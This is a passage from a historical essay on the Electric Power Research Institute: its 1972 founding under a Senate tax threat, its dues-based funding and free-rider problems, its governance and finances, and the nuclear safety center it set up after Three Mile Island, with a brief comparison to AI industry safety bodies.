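# The Electric Power Research Institute as an industry-funded safety research body, and whether AI developers could build one like it

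## The 1965 blackout, a proposed federal tax and the founding of EPRI

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is an American nonprofit that does research for the companies that make and deliver electricity. Utilities founded it in 1972 to pool their research money. Its main offices and laboratories are in Palo Alto, California; Charlotte, North Carolina; Knoxville, Tennessee; and Lenox, Massachusetts. Its work ranges from power lines and coal boilers to nuclear reactors, and much of the American industry's research on nuclear safety has been done through it. EPRI works with 450 energy companies in 45 countries, according to EPRI Journal's *An Enduring Mission* (2022). According to EPRI Journal (2010), its members accounted for more than 90 percent of the electricity generated and delivered in the United States.

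EPRI is a pooled research body, an organization that several firms in one industry fund to do research they can all use. The firms that fund such a body own the plants and failure records its researchers need, but they also stand to lose money from an unwelcome finding. Leading AI developers have been in a similar position since 2023, when four of them founded a joint nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on the safety of their most capable systems. EPRI was founded about half a century earlier.

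A utility is a company or public agency that supplies electricity. In 1972 it was usually a local monopoly with prices set by a state commission. A utility's customers are called ratepayers because the rates they pay cover whatever costs the commission allows. If a utility persuaded its commission that research was a proper cost, it could therefore charge its ratepayers for it, and no rival could undercut it.

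Reactor vendors, such as Westinghouse and General Electric, design and sell reactors, and the utilities that buy them own and run them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, has its own research office. It was established in 1975, after EPRI, according to the timeline in EPRI's *Fifty Years of R&D Achievements*. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant, to inspect and rate one another's plants. INPO does no research, but it can inspect plants, which EPRI has no power to do.

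### The blackout of 9 November 1965

During the evening rush hour on 9 November 1965, protective equipment disconnected a 230-kilovolt transmission line near the Canadian border. When a connected grid loses a line, the power on that line shifts immediately to the remaining lines. If those are already close to their limits, their protective equipment disconnects them too, and the failure spreads. The 1965 failure covered 80,000 square miles within minutes, Brent Barker wrote in EPRI Journal (2012). It left 30 million people without power in eight northeastern states and the provinces of Ontario and Quebec, some for as long as 13 hours. It stranded at least 800,000 people in the New York subway.

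The utilities of the Northeast had connected their systems to make them more reliable, so that a company in trouble could draw power from its neighbors. Each company ran only its own system, with no one running the whole network, and the failure spread through the connections between them.

That is a problem of coordination, and the industry responded by coordinating more. It formed ten reliability councils to set standards, share information and get neighboring companies to plan together. Congress saw the matter in much the same way. When another large failure hit the mid-Atlantic states on 5 June 1967, a year and a half after the great blackout, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing the next day under its chairman, Warren Magnuson of Washington. The committee's printed record, *Mid-Atlantic Power Failure of June 5, 1967* (1967), includes a draft Electric Power Reliability Act. The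 same committee would later frighten the utilities into founding EPRI.

### A research plan without the money

The idea of a joint research organization was older than the blackout. Nilo Lindgren, a technology writer who interviewed a dozen or more of the people involved for EPRI Journal's *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978), traced it to 1954. That year Williams Lewis, a consulting engineer in Palo Alto, and Jesse Hobson, director of the Stanford Research Institute, began presenting papers on it at an engineering society's meetings. Lewis conceded that he and Hobson were gadflies and that the idea needed somebody closer to the industry.

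Joseph Swidler chaired the Federal Power Commission, which regulated interstate sales of power. In 1963 he told the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of the investor-owned utilities, that its research lacked any system or direction and that the country's largest industry could not go on this way. The utilities responded by forming the Electric Research Council, a set of part-time committees that sponsored joint studies on a modest scale through the late 1960s.

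Until then utilities had mostly left research to the manufacturers who sold them equipment. By the 1960s this arrangement had begun to fail, for reasons that had little to do with blackouts. Coal and oil plants were running into limits of temperature and pressure, so each new generation of plants saved less fuel than the last. Nuclear power still needed a great deal of work, and fusion would need far more. Shearon Harris, head of Carolina Power & Light and president of the Edison Electric Institute, told Lindgren that manufacturers could not be expected to invest heavily and wait 30 years for a return. Chauncey Starr, EPRI's first president, said that the grid as a whole now mattered more than any component, and no vendor sold the whole grid. Its performance had become the job of the utilities' own engineers, who had no technical center to turn to.

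In 1971 the Electric Research Council published a study, known in the industry as the green book, of the research the industry would need up to the end of the century. It put the cost at $30 billion over three decades, including any government contribution. That averaged $1 billion a year, when the council was spending between $7 million and $10 million a year and cost-conscious utilities already thought this rather a lot. Part-time committees could not have delivered a hundredfold increase.

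Harris remembered very few chief executives who saw the value of a coordinated long-term program. Most wanted to know how soon a million dollars would buy something their customers could see and appreciate.

### The Senate's tax

Magnuson and Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, a senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, did not believe that the industry would ever organize its own research. The senators thought the country's 3,500 or so electricity suppliers were too varied in size and ownership to plan research together, and the vendors too narrowly focused to do it for them. They proposed a federal agency for electric power research and development, funded by a tax on electricity.

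The form of the proposed tax is uncertain. Lindgren described a tax on each kilowatt-hour, feeding a trust fund for the agency. Barker, writing 34 years later in the same magazine, described a tax of 1 percent on the utilities' gross revenue. These are different taxes, because only a tax on revenue rises with the price of power. Neither writer quotes the bill. There is some reason to prefer the kilowatt-hour version, since Lindgren was closer to the events and had talked to Harris, but Lindgren gave no rate.

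The Senate Commerce Committee's *Energy research and development* (1972) records hearings held on 15 and 16 March 1972 on Amendment 364 to the bill S. 1684. According to Lindgren, the utilities first testified against the tax to the same committee that month, so Amendment 364 was very probably the tax proposal. The plan for a federal power research program returned in the next Congress as S. 357, a bill to amend the Federal Power Act.

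This hearing is easily confused with another from the same year. On 10 August 1972 Hollings chaired a joint session on two bills, S. 3641 and S. 3802, which the U.S. Senate's *Council on Energy Policy* (1973) reproduces. Consumer and environmental groups testified, including the Consumer Federation of America and the Environmental Defense Fund. The bills concerned a nine-member advisory board and a three-member council in the Executive Office of the President, which would gather energy statistics and draw up a national plan. Neither bill's purposes included a research tax.

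The utilities had begun preparing an answer before the March hearings. Harris took the green book's preliminary findings to George Bloom, president of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which brings the state commissions together. At its fall 1971 convention, NARUC passed a resolution that called on the industry to carry out the program and opened the way for commissions to let utilities recover the cost through customers' rates. The resolution may have been the most valuable thing Harris obtained, because without it each utility that joined would have been asking its shareholders to pay for research that every other utility could use.

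In March 1972 Harris testified with Charles Luce, the chairman of Consolidated Edison, who came from Magnuson's home state. They asked the senators to hold off for one year while the industry built its own institute. Harris promised that if the industry failed, he would return to Washington and support Magnuson's bill. The senators remained skeptical but granted the year.

Ratepayers would have paid under either plan, through a tax under the Senate's and through rates that state commissions approved under Harris's. The utilities stood to lose control over the research under the Senate's plan, because a federal agency would have chosen the questions. Harris's plan left that choice to an institute whose board the industry filled.

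Harris also had to reassure the equipment vendors. If the new institute developed equipment, it might compete unfairly with them and weaken their incentive to keep funding their own research. Harris therefore argued that the vendors should keep their traditional role and that the institute should take on longer and riskier projects, some so large that the government would have to join in.

Harris travelled the country using the year's grace as a deadline to persuade utilities to join. The potential members were 183 investor-owned companies, 900 cooperatives and the 3,000 members of the American Public Power Association, and membership would be voluntary for all of them. Harris told Lindgren that his pitch to chief executives was that they had a year, and that if they put the institute together in that time they could manage it themselves.

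### How far the blackout explains EPRI

EPRI's own histories usually begin with the 1965 blackout. Starr called it the institute's "real genesis", Barker wrote that it triggered EPRI's creation, and the 2022 anniversary article opens with commuters stuck in the New York subway. But in a paper about its advisory council, EPRI (1981) described its origins in a single sentence, which cites the utilities' study of their own needs and a Senate proposal to tax electricity for a federally managed program, and does not mention the blackout.

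The dates fit the simpler account. Swidler's speech came two years before the blackout. The Senate hearings of March 1972 came more than six years after it, and EPRI started work about nine months later. The reliability councils, the direct result of the blackout, were formed between the blackout and the hearings and had no connection to laboratories.

The research plan and budget are further evidence that preventing another blackout was not EPRI's main purpose. The 1965 blackout was a failure of transmission, but the green book dealt largely with generation, because its planners expected demand to keep doubling every ten years and did not think existing technology could keep up. They wanted better reactors, fusion, advanced coal plants and renewable sources. Once EPRI existed, Starr proposed that it spend as much on coal as on nuclear power, and each took about a quarter of the operating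 budget.

The blackout made the industry's fragmentation a political subject. Lindgren and Barker both trace the Senate's interest in electricity research to the public criticism that began in November 1965, and this is plausible, since Magnuson chaired the committee in 1967 as well as in 1972. But by August 1972, when Hollings opened the hearing, the senators were concerned about energy shortages, environmental damage, soaring prices and the lack of incentives to conserve. The 2022 article adds the Middle East war of 1967 and the energy crisis of the early 1970s to the background. Only the shortages before the Arab oil embargo can have helped to bring EPRI about, because the embargo began in October 1973, when EPRI had been at work for most of a year.

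The proposed tax explains why EPRI was founded when it was and why the utilities paid for it. They had a plan by 1971, but could probably have left it as a plan for some time while spending $7 million to $10 million a year. They turned it into an institution only when they faced the prospect of a federal agency by a set date. The tax proposal would not have been enough by itself. Harris could ask for a year's delay because the green book already existed and the state commissioners had already agreed in principle to let utilities include the cost in their rates.

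Nearly all of this evidence comes from EPRI's founders through EPRI's own publications, and they benefit from a story in which far-sighted executives save the industry from federal intervention. But on the central point, the account does the industry little credit. Harris, who had led the industry's trade association, recalled that very few utility executives saw the value of a coordinated effort, and Lindgren, writing in EPRI's magazine, called Magnuson's proposed legislation a powerful catalyst.

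### Starr's terms

The utilities' search committee, led by Jack Horton of Southern California Edison, wanted a scientist with an international reputation who could also run a large organization. Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, was already on its list. Harris met Starr at a seminar in the spring of 1972 and asked him over lunch to suggest candidates. After hearing the job described, Starr said he might be interested himself.

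Starr, who was 60, had worked on the Manhattan Project at Oak Ridge and then spent twenty years at North American Aviation, where he built up its reactor business, Atomics International, from half a dozen people to more than 3,500. His 1969 paper in *Science*, "Social Benefits Versus Technological Risk", had helped establish the practice of weighing a technology's dangers against its benefits in numbers. The first head of the utilities' research institute thus came from the business of designing reactors, rather than from a utility or an ordinary university career. Rene Males, one of EPRI's division directors, admitted to Lindgren that some outsiders saw Starr as an "unreformed nuclear enthusiast", and that this hurt Starr's standing as an objective spokesman.

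Before accepting, Starr wrote in a three-page letter that EPRI would be a "quasi-public corporation" and a trustee of public funds. Since the public would scrutinize the institute, it should be ready to justify its activities in public. Its research would need complete objectivity and intellectual integrity, and it should bring in people concerned with environmental and social effects as well as engineers. Starr wrote that the utilities would benefit too, because the support of a broad intellectual community would add to EPRI's influence and the institute would become a symbol of the industry's sense of social responsibility.

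The letter also proposed that EPRI employ research managers and own no hardware laboratories. The managers would hire universities, companies and government laboratories to do the work. This let the institute start quickly and let a manager put a Stanford academic, a General Electric engineer and a national laboratory on the same project.

EPRI's histories agree that Starr took the job on a promise of independence, but they describe the promise differently. In Lindgren's 1978 account, the industry offered him a five-year contract with "no strings" attached to the president's powers. In the 2012 account, Starr insisted before accepting that the board not interfere for five years. In the 2022 article, his condition was that the research be independent and serve society at large. The 1978 account, which rests on interviews with the participants only five years after the event, is the most modest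 of the three, describing only an executive's freedom to manage.

A research body's independence has four separate parts: who pays, who picks the questions, who decides on publication, and who can check the results. The no-strings contract gave Starr freedom to pick the questions, and he used it, announcing EPRI's objectives and program at a press conference before his first meeting with the board. The utilities continued to pay. On publication and checking, the passages of the letter that EPRI Journal has printed contain no rules, only principles such as the duty to justify the institute's work in public.

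The freedom also lasted only until Starr's term ended at the start of 1978. The board chose Floyd Culler, a former deputy director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to succeed him as president.

### The first year, and what the utilities asked for

Starr started on 1 January 1973, in two rooms in Los Angeles, as EPRI's only employee. The institute took over research projects that the Electric Research Council and the Edison Electric Institute had been managing. Within weeks, before it had headed notepaper, it had to defend its existence, because the plan for a federal program was back before the Senate as S. 357. The catalogue entry for the U.S. Congress' *Energy research and development II* lists the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the Georgetown law professor William Rodgers among the witnesses at the 1973 hearing, along with Starr and Harris. Lindgren wrote, without naming anyone, that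 some people thought the whole thing was a sham and publicly doubted that the industry could get it going. Starr recalled being amused by the criticism and annoyed that the senators gave it any credence.

The senators did not get their tax-funded agency, and the utilities kept control of their own research program. Federal energy research still grew greatly. Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977, and by 1978 EPRI Journal described the federal research budget as orders of magnitude larger than EPRI's.

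Starr hired people before drawing up an organization chart, and the institute went four months without one. It put its headquarters in Palo Alto because a survey by the consultants McKinsey found that professionals most wanted to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Starr and the others had also considered Washington but rejected it as too political. EPRI had 20 people when it moved to Palo Alto in September 1973 and nearly 100 by the end of the year. At the start of 1978 it had almost 420 people, over 900 projects and a budget of more than $220 million. That budget was much larger than the old council's, but only about a fifth of the annual spending the green book had called for from industry and government together.

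Starr had not planned for this growth. He had expected a staff of perhaps 300 running a few large, long-range projects, and David Saxe, the head of administration, thought even that was high. But the utilities began bringing EPRI their current problems, many of which Starr and Saxe had assumed the companies had under control. The utilities had spent $400 million on scrubbers, which remove sulfur from chimney gases, and pressed EPRI to get involved because the scrubbers worked badly. Then the owners of a group of boiling water reactors with a containment design known as Mark I came to EPRI. It agreed to work on the questions that all of those plants shared, and left the repair of any particular design to the utility that owned it and its suppliers.

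## Who pays for EPRI and who steers it

Even after the state commissioners' resolution of 1971, no utility had to pay for EPRI's research. Voluntary research funding is fragile because companies that don't pay can often use the results just as well as those that do.

### Why a single utility pays for too little research

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred utilities own the same kind of pipe and that it tends to crack. A $10 million project would find the cause and save each utility $500,000. The industry would save $50 million, five times the cost. But a utility that paid for the project alone would spend $10 million to save $500,000, so no utility does it.

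If all hundred utilities share the bill, each pays $100,000 and ends up $400,000 better off. But if the results are open to everyone, a utility that refuses to pay still saves $500,000 and keeps its $100,000. The other 99 see their shares rise only slightly, to about $101,000. Each of them has the same incentive to stop paying, though, and the bill for those who stay grows as others leave.

| Utilities that pay | Cost to each payer | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
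|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | gains $400,000 | none |
| 50 | $200,000 | gains $300,000 | gains $500,000 |
| 20 | $500,000 | breaks even | gains $500,000 |
| 10 | $1,000,000 | would lose $500,000, so the project stops | gains nothing |

If there are fewer than 20 payers, the project collapses, and the industry gives up $50 million in savings to avoid spending $10 million. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

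A tax solves the free-rider problem by making everyone pay, as the Senate's proposed tax on electricity would have done. Withholding the results from non-payers also works, because a utility that refused to pay would save $100,000 and lose $500,000 in benefits. But withholding them is wasteful, because telling one more utility why its pipes crack costs almost nothing.

### Dues that customers paid

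For most of its first two decades, EPRI did not rely much on either remedy. It could not tax anyone, and in 1981 it described its technical information as available to the public on request. Utilities stayed members mainly because membership cost their owners very little.

EPRI's board set each utility's dues by a formula that took into account its number of customers, the size of its power generation and its revenue, according to the National Academies Press' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*, an appendix based on 1997 interviews with EPRI managers. The dues bought access to all research results and the chance to serve on committees and the board. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Committee on Energy Research and Development* (1985) described the payments as proportional to electricity sales, and EPRI Journal's *EPRI's 20th Anniversary* (1993) as based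 on revenue and sales. The accounts may refer to different years. In all of them, a large utility paid more than a small one, roughly in line with what it stood to gain, and nobody had to bargain over each project.

Once a state commission accepted EPRI dues as an allowed cost, customers paid them. In the example, a utility with 500,000 customers could recover its $100,000 by charging each customer 20 cents more a year. Refusing to join would have saved each customer 20 cents a year but would not have saved shareholders any money.

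Some utilities could even profit from research. In *Electric Utility Restructuring*, testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the General Accounting Office, Rezendes (1998) explained that utilities could earn a fixed return on research projects that commissions allowed into the rate base, the investment on which a regulated company may make a profit. Because each utility had a monopoly in its territory, it lost nothing when a neighbor used the same result. The sums were small compared with customers' bills. Research managers told the agency that their companies spent an average of about 0.3 percent of their 1994 revenue on research of all kinds.

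Because dues were tied to sales, members' payments declined when high energy prices held back demand in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Floyd Culler, Starr's successor, personally lobbied utility chief executives to raise the dues formula but failed. For part of his term, EPRI's budget shrank slightly after inflation, according to EPRI Journal.

### Commissions and critics

No national regulator approved EPRI's dues, but one did approve the funding of the Gas Research Institute, the gas industry's pooled research body, which dates from 1976. Each year the institute submitted its program and budget to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approved a small surcharge on gas that member pipelines carried between states. For 1985, FERC approved a budget of $132.7 million and a surcharge of 1.25 cents per thousand cubic feet. State commissions then had to accept the surcharge as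 a reasonable cost. Colorado's commission challenged the arrangement in a federal appeals court and lost in 1981.

EPRI's members had to persuade each state commission separately, and any commission could refuse. In exchange, EPRI avoided the yearly federal program review that the gas institute faced. In 1984, FERC's staff argued that the gas institute's planned growth was excessive, but the commissioners overruled them.

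Charles Stalon, a FERC commissioner, told a gas research conference in 1984 that regulatory agencies "are not designed to make good decisions on research funding" because their proceedings are adversarial, they treat the applicant with suspicion, and they define costs and benefits narrowly. The Energy Bar Association committee agreed that a research body's members and the public could fairly ask what they were getting, since EPRI had by then authorized research with an estimated cost of nearly $4 billion. The committee answered with a list of EPRI's products, including a field kit that tests transformer oil for toxic chemicals called PCBs, and fuel assemblies that let reactors run longer between refuelings. The list included only successes, so it could not show whether the whole program had been worth the money.

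Regulators have refused to let companies charge customers for costs that resemble EPRI's dues. In 1984 FERC barred a gas pipeline company from recovering $12.7 million it had spent on three abandoned projects. It accepted that the company had acted prudently, but held that the projects had never got far enough for customers to expect a benefit. Utility Dive reported that Kentucky's commission refused to let Kentucky Utilities charge customers for its dues to the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association. The commission found that the utility had not shown the charge was fair, and it opposed making customers fund public relations and regulatory advocacy. Environmental and consumer groups pressed federal regulators to take the same position. EPRI's dues are easier to defend against this objection as long as EPRI does research and leaves lobbying to the trade association.

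Kentucky's commission has looked at EPRI spending too. Papers filed with it in 2025 include EPRI's list of the programs that one member, East Kentucky Power Cooperative, had bought that year, with the posted price and the price paid for each.

Ralph Nader, the best-known consumer advocate to attack EPRI, worried instead that the industry would pay too little. Starr recalled twenty years later in EPRI Journal that Nader, at the Senate hearing in early 1973, had called the institute a sham meant to hold off the federal agency and predicted that it would fail because utilities would never support it. The next twenty years proved him wrong on that point. EPRI opened with commitments of $60 million and by the early 1980s was spending several times as much.

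### Committees, contractors and a council without a vote

According to EPRI's paper on its Advisory Council, by 1981 it had 650 industry sponsors, which owned about 70 percent of the country's generating capacity, and it had $270 million for its 1982 program. The utilities that owned the other 30 percent could ask for its reports without paying dues. Members' share of capacity later peaked at about 90 percent.

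About 450 industry representatives reviewed EPRI's program. They sat on task forces, on committees attached to each technical division, and on the Research Advisory Committee, whose members were utility research directors, engineering vice presidents and other senior technical staff. The board above them consisted largely of utility chief executives.

Once a year the board and the Research Advisory Committee met to set the total budget and divide it among broad fields such as generation, transmission and the environment. The staff and the division committees supplied lists of projects, which were usually approved as proposed. If a division faced a cut, its staff ranked the projects and dropped the lowest. Members therefore controlled how much EPRI spent and on which fields, while the staff had most of the say over individual projects.

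The utilities had given up some power to reach this point. Under the Electric Research Council, EPRI's predecessor, utility committees had managed research projects themselves. Starr made those committees advisory and put EPRI's own staff in charge, which he said took "a lot of pain." Lou Elsaesser, who came from the trade association to help with the transfer, had to calm utilities that feared losing their authority. He told them they were now the brains who would tell EPRI what needed doing. Ludwig Lischer of Commonwealth Edison, the first chairman of the Research Advisory Committee, said its job was to separate the imperative from the important and from things that "just would be nice to do."

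By 1981, the utilities' current problems had shifted the program's emphasis "in a major way" to nearer-term technical questions. Culler accepted the change with regret, according to EPRI Journal. When skeptics objected, he asked how EPRI could refuse clients who were in deep trouble.

Starr did refuse some of what the industry wanted. Utilities were raising about $300 million as their share of a joint project with the government to build a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, and were collecting the money alongside their first payments to EPRI. Some expected EPRI to help run the project, but Starr successfully argued that this would overwhelm the young institute.

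Contracting the work out also limited what members could control. Some people had wanted a central laboratory like AT&T's Bell Laboratories, but Starr thought that high-voltage equipment would cost far more than electronics. In 1981 EPRI said that contracting also let it use existing facilities, put results in the hands of companies that might sell them, and change direction quickly. EPRI insisted on settling who would own any patents and on a right to audit contractors' costs, and contractors nearly always agreed after long negotiations.

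The public's formal channel was the Advisory Council, whose 25 members included seven state utility commissioners chosen by their national association, NARUC. EPRI's board appointed the council, and EPRI's staff served as its secretariat. The council reviewed the program for balance and relevance to the public interest but had no vote over it. It also advised on political and social trends and carried out studies at the request of the board or the president. EPRI did not expect it to reach a consensus or to settle disputes between supporters and opponents of the industry.

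The commissioners had more power than their council seats suggest, because in their own states they decided whether customers would pay the dues. They used this power at least once, in the 1970s, when NARUC asked EPRI to study how utilities should design their rates. The first item in EPRI's bylaws barred it from the business and financial side of the industry, but EPRI agreed, "very reluctantly," Starr told EPRI Journal. The other 18 council members had no comparable power over EPRI, and the board could ignore them.

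### Competition and the cafeteria

EPRI's funding depended on utilities that had no competitors and could pass their costs on to customers, and in the 1990s both conditions weakened. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 encouraged competition in wholesale power. In 1996 FERC ordered utilities to open their transmission lines to other producers. By March 1998 at least 17 states, with more than half the country's retail customers, had adopted plans to restructure their electricity industries.

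A utility that expected to compete had reason to cut any cost its rivals did not bear. It also had reason to dislike shared research, because the results might help a competitor more than itself. In the earlier example, a utility that saves $500,000 on pipes gains no advantage over a rival that saves the same amount.

Rezendes testified that members' contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996, in 1995 dollars. Of the 80 companies the General Accounting Office contacted, 12 had left EPRI in those two years. Most of the others stayed and paid less. Utilities' total research spending fell by about a third between 1993 and 1996, and managers moved what remained toward proprietary projects that would pay back quickly.

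EPRI responded by selling its program in pieces. It had already moved some way in this direction. Separately financed groups of reactor owners had paid since the 1970s for work on problems they shared, such as corrosion in steam generators, and from 1990 a scheme called tailored collaboration let members add money for topics they chose. By 1997 most of the program worked like this. EPRI managers called it "cafeteria style," and the National Academies Press appendix describes the steps:

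1. A business unit drafts a project, and EPRI estimates the number of likely users, the benefits and costs, and the chance of technical success.
2. Technical committees endorse it, and the board approves a menu of such projects in principle.
3. Companies buy shares. The price depends on how many take part and may be adjusted for their size.
4. The project goes ahead only if enough companies buy in. Companies that do not pay do not see the results.

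Each company's vote on the board also came to be weighted by how much it took part in the area under discussion. Only about 10 percent of EPRI's clients still supported all or most of the program.

This is the remedy of excluding companies that don't pay, and it solved a problem. In the 1980s, EPRI managers had worried that in some areas only about 10 percent of results came into wide use within three to five years. A company that has paid for a particular result is more likely to use it, and EPRI now promised to deliver results at a fixed price and on a fixed schedule.

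The new system also stopped projects that the old one would have funded. In the pipe example, if only 15 of the hundred utilities sign up, each must pay about $667,000 for a result worth $500,000 to it, so the project goes unfunded even though the industry would gain $50 million. EPRI managers conceded that long-term and risky projects suffered most. They set aside about 12 percent of the budget for strategic research, half of it for the business units and half for a central group. Safety research faces a further problem in such a market because some of its benefit goes to people who live near a plant and do not buy shares in projects.

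Some utility managers, state officials and EPRI officials wanted a national charge, which no supplier could avoid, on all electricity entering the transmission grid. It would have resembled the tax that the utilities had founded EPRI to escape, except that EPRI could have received the money. Many utility research managers were wary of any new charge but thought this one fairer than a system in which some companies paid nothing. EPRI's recent accounts show no income from such a charge.

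EPRI also changed how it described itself. EPRI Journal (1998) called it a company that provided "innovative products and services" to more than 700 energy-related organizations in 40 countries.

### The money now

EPRI's revenue in 2025 was $509.6 million, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements* for that year. Consumer prices have slightly more than doubled since 1995, so the $424 million that members contributed in 1994 would be roughly $900 million in 2025 money, and the $300 million of 1996 roughly $630 million. By this measure EPRI has never regained its size before deregulation, even counting income other than members' dues. The 2023 figures in the table come from the 2024 statements.

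| Millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 466.6 | 491.7 | 509.6 |
| Membership | 237.1 | 238.5 | 244.4 |
| Supplemental funding and contracts | 228.0 | 250.2 | 261.8 |
| Federal and state contracts and grants (part of supplemental) | 27.5 | 34.4 | 67.3 |
| Spending on the nuclear program | 182.5 | 180.7 | 184.4 |

Supplemental revenue, which pays for particular projects, overtook membership revenue in 2024. Membership fees also largely buy programs that members choose. East Kentucky Power Cooperative's list for 2025 has separate entries for boiler life and power plant piping, and a three-year commitment to spend at least $250,000 outside the nuclear program. It also records the cooperative's coal capacity, transmission load and other measures of size, which EPRI presumably uses to set its prices.

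Nuclear work is the largest program, at 36 percent of spending in 2025. Work on other forms of generation is second, at 16 percent.

Federal and state contracts and grants made up about 13 percent of EPRI's revenue in 2025, up from 6 percent in 2023. Without them, supplemental revenue would have fallen by about $21 million that year. The full public share is larger, because government bodies such as the Bonneville Power Administration are also EPRI members.

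EPRI also does more of its own work than Starr planned. In 2025 it spent $279.7 million on salaries and benefits and $115.9 million on outside services and professional fees.

EPRI's members come from the United States and more than 38 other countries. According to its website in July 2025, the nuclear program works with the owners or operators of more than 360 reactors, nearly 85 percent of the world's commercial units. The United States has fewer than 100 reactors, so most of those in the program are abroad. EPRI's revenue figures do not show foreign members' payments separately. EPRI must follow American export rules when it serves foreign members, and in 2023 it found that it had misclassified some nuclear products under those rules, which let members see material they were not authorized to have. It reported the error to the Department of Energy and had not heard of any penalty by the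 end of 2025.

Members still hold most of the seats on EPRI's board. In 2025 people from member companies filled up to 36 of the 40 seats, and their companies provided about 45 percent of membership funding and 32 percent of supplemental funding. EPRI's *Board of Directors Roster* (2025) lists executives from Exelon, Southern Company and Constellation, the head of East Kentucky Power Cooperative, and a representative of the authority that links the power grids of the Gulf states. Critics could argue that such a board lets members shape EPRI's results.

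Technology companies have begun to appear alongside utilities among EPRI's collaborators. *Riding the Wave* (Austin, 2025), a set of slides for a nuclear industry exhibition in China, lists them and promotes EPRI's Open Power AI Consortium, which collects data and develops AI models for the power industry. The slides do not include the amounts these companies pay, and EPRI's accounts do not list their payments separately.

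## After Three Mile Island: the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center

EPRI had been funding reactor research for six years when the American nuclear industry had its worst accident, at Three Mile Island. Within about three weeks, the utilities had the new Nuclear Safety Analysis Center working inside EPRI to find out what had happened and prevent it from happening at other plants.

### The accident, and the warning nobody passed on

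At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Heat built up in the reactor's cooling water, and three seconds later a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The reactor shut down as designed and the pressure fell, but the valve stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. The control room showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve. As the pressure dropped, water in the core began to boil. Steam pockets pushed water up into the pressurizer, the tank whose level the operators used to judge how full the system was. They concluded that the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically. An operator finally stopped the leak 2 hours and 18 minutes into the accident by closing a backup valve. By then the upper part of the core had boiled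 dry, and the fuel partly melted. According to EPRI Journal's *Nuclear Safety After TMI* (1980), people near the plant received less radiation from the accident than from natural sources.

A relief valve had stuck open in much the same way in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse operators saw the pressurizer fill and cut back the emergency cooling. But their reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, so its core gave off far less heat, and they recognized the leak and closed the block valve after about twenty minutes. The fuel was not damaged.

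Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox realized that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and early in 1978 they urged the company to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so by March 1979. Other plants were unlikely to hear of the event any other way. Utilities had to report safety-related events to the NRC, which received about 300 reports a month, most of them on minor faults. EPRI Journal wrote that the NRC was often very slow to review them and did not quickly pass on what it learned. Reactor vendors responded only when an owner or the NRC asked, and the utilities had no system of their own. The criticism also applies to EPRI, which had a nuclear division throughout this time.

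The event, a slow leak through a stuck valve, was also of a kind that had received little attention. Analysts had studied such leaks, but neither they nor the regulators had given them as much weight as a large pipe suddenly bursting, the accident the NRC used as its basis for licensing reactors.

### A center inside EPRI

Within days of the accident, the Edison Electric Institute formed a committee of utility executives under Floyd Lewis, the chairman of Middle South Utilities. The committee asked EPRI to set up the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center (NSAC), which started work by mid-April 1979. By June 1980 it had a staff of 50, including 35 technical experts. Its director, Edwin Zebroski, had spent 17 years at General Electric before joining EPRI. Westinghouse and Commonwealth Edison lent NSAC people who knew the plants in detail, and Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the damaged reactor,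 lent one. NSAC's job was to find remedies, not to place blame, which made such loans easier to accept.

An EPRI team under Zebroski and Milton Levenson, the head of the nuclear division, had already gone to the plant to advise its owner. One question there was whether a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel could collect enough oxygen to explode. Some NRC staff feared it could, because radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Their calculations left out the hydrogen already in the water, which recombined with the oxygen as fast as it formed. The industry's experts included it and concluded that the bubble could not burn. EPRI Journal, though not a neutral source, was right to side with them on the chemistry.

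Being part of EPRI gave NSAC a legal home and a staff to draw on, and EPRI exempted the center from some of its procedures. EPRI often took three to six months to negotiate a research contract, but Zebroski told the regulators that NSAC could agree on the work with a contractor at a meeting and send a letter of intent the same afternoon. The transcript of that briefing, the NRC's *Discussion of Progress, Status & Plans of the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center* (1980), is the fullest record of how the center worked.

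Every nuclear utility in the country, public and private, helped pay for NSAC in 1979. EPRI as a whole never had such complete support, probably because an accident at one plant cost the owners of all the others money. The NRC ordered every Babcock & Wilcox reactor to shut down for modifications and stopped licensing new plants of any make for months. Replacement power for the two Three Mile Island units cost about $24 million a month. For 1980, the investor-owned utilities aimed to give NSAC $7.5 million, which would have bought less than ten days of that power. A utility could still save money by letting others pay, but far less than it stood to lose from another accident.

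A committee of utility executives supervised NSAC, meeting about every five weeks. The committee's chairman, Byron Lee of Commonwealth Edison, called it a technical board of directors. A separate committee of outside scientists advised NSAC. It included Norman Rasmussen, who had led the first large study of reactor accident risks.

### Reconstructing the accident

NSAC published its first report on the accident in July 1979, two supplements that autumn, and a major update in March 1980. The staff rebuilt the sequence second by second. They relied as far as possible on evidence the plant's instruments had recorded on tape or paper charts, and left the operators' psychology to other investigators. They had so much material that they built a computer index for 100,000 records, which any utility could search by telephone. They also gave their data to the 12-member Presidential Commission under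 John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and to the NRC's own inquiry.

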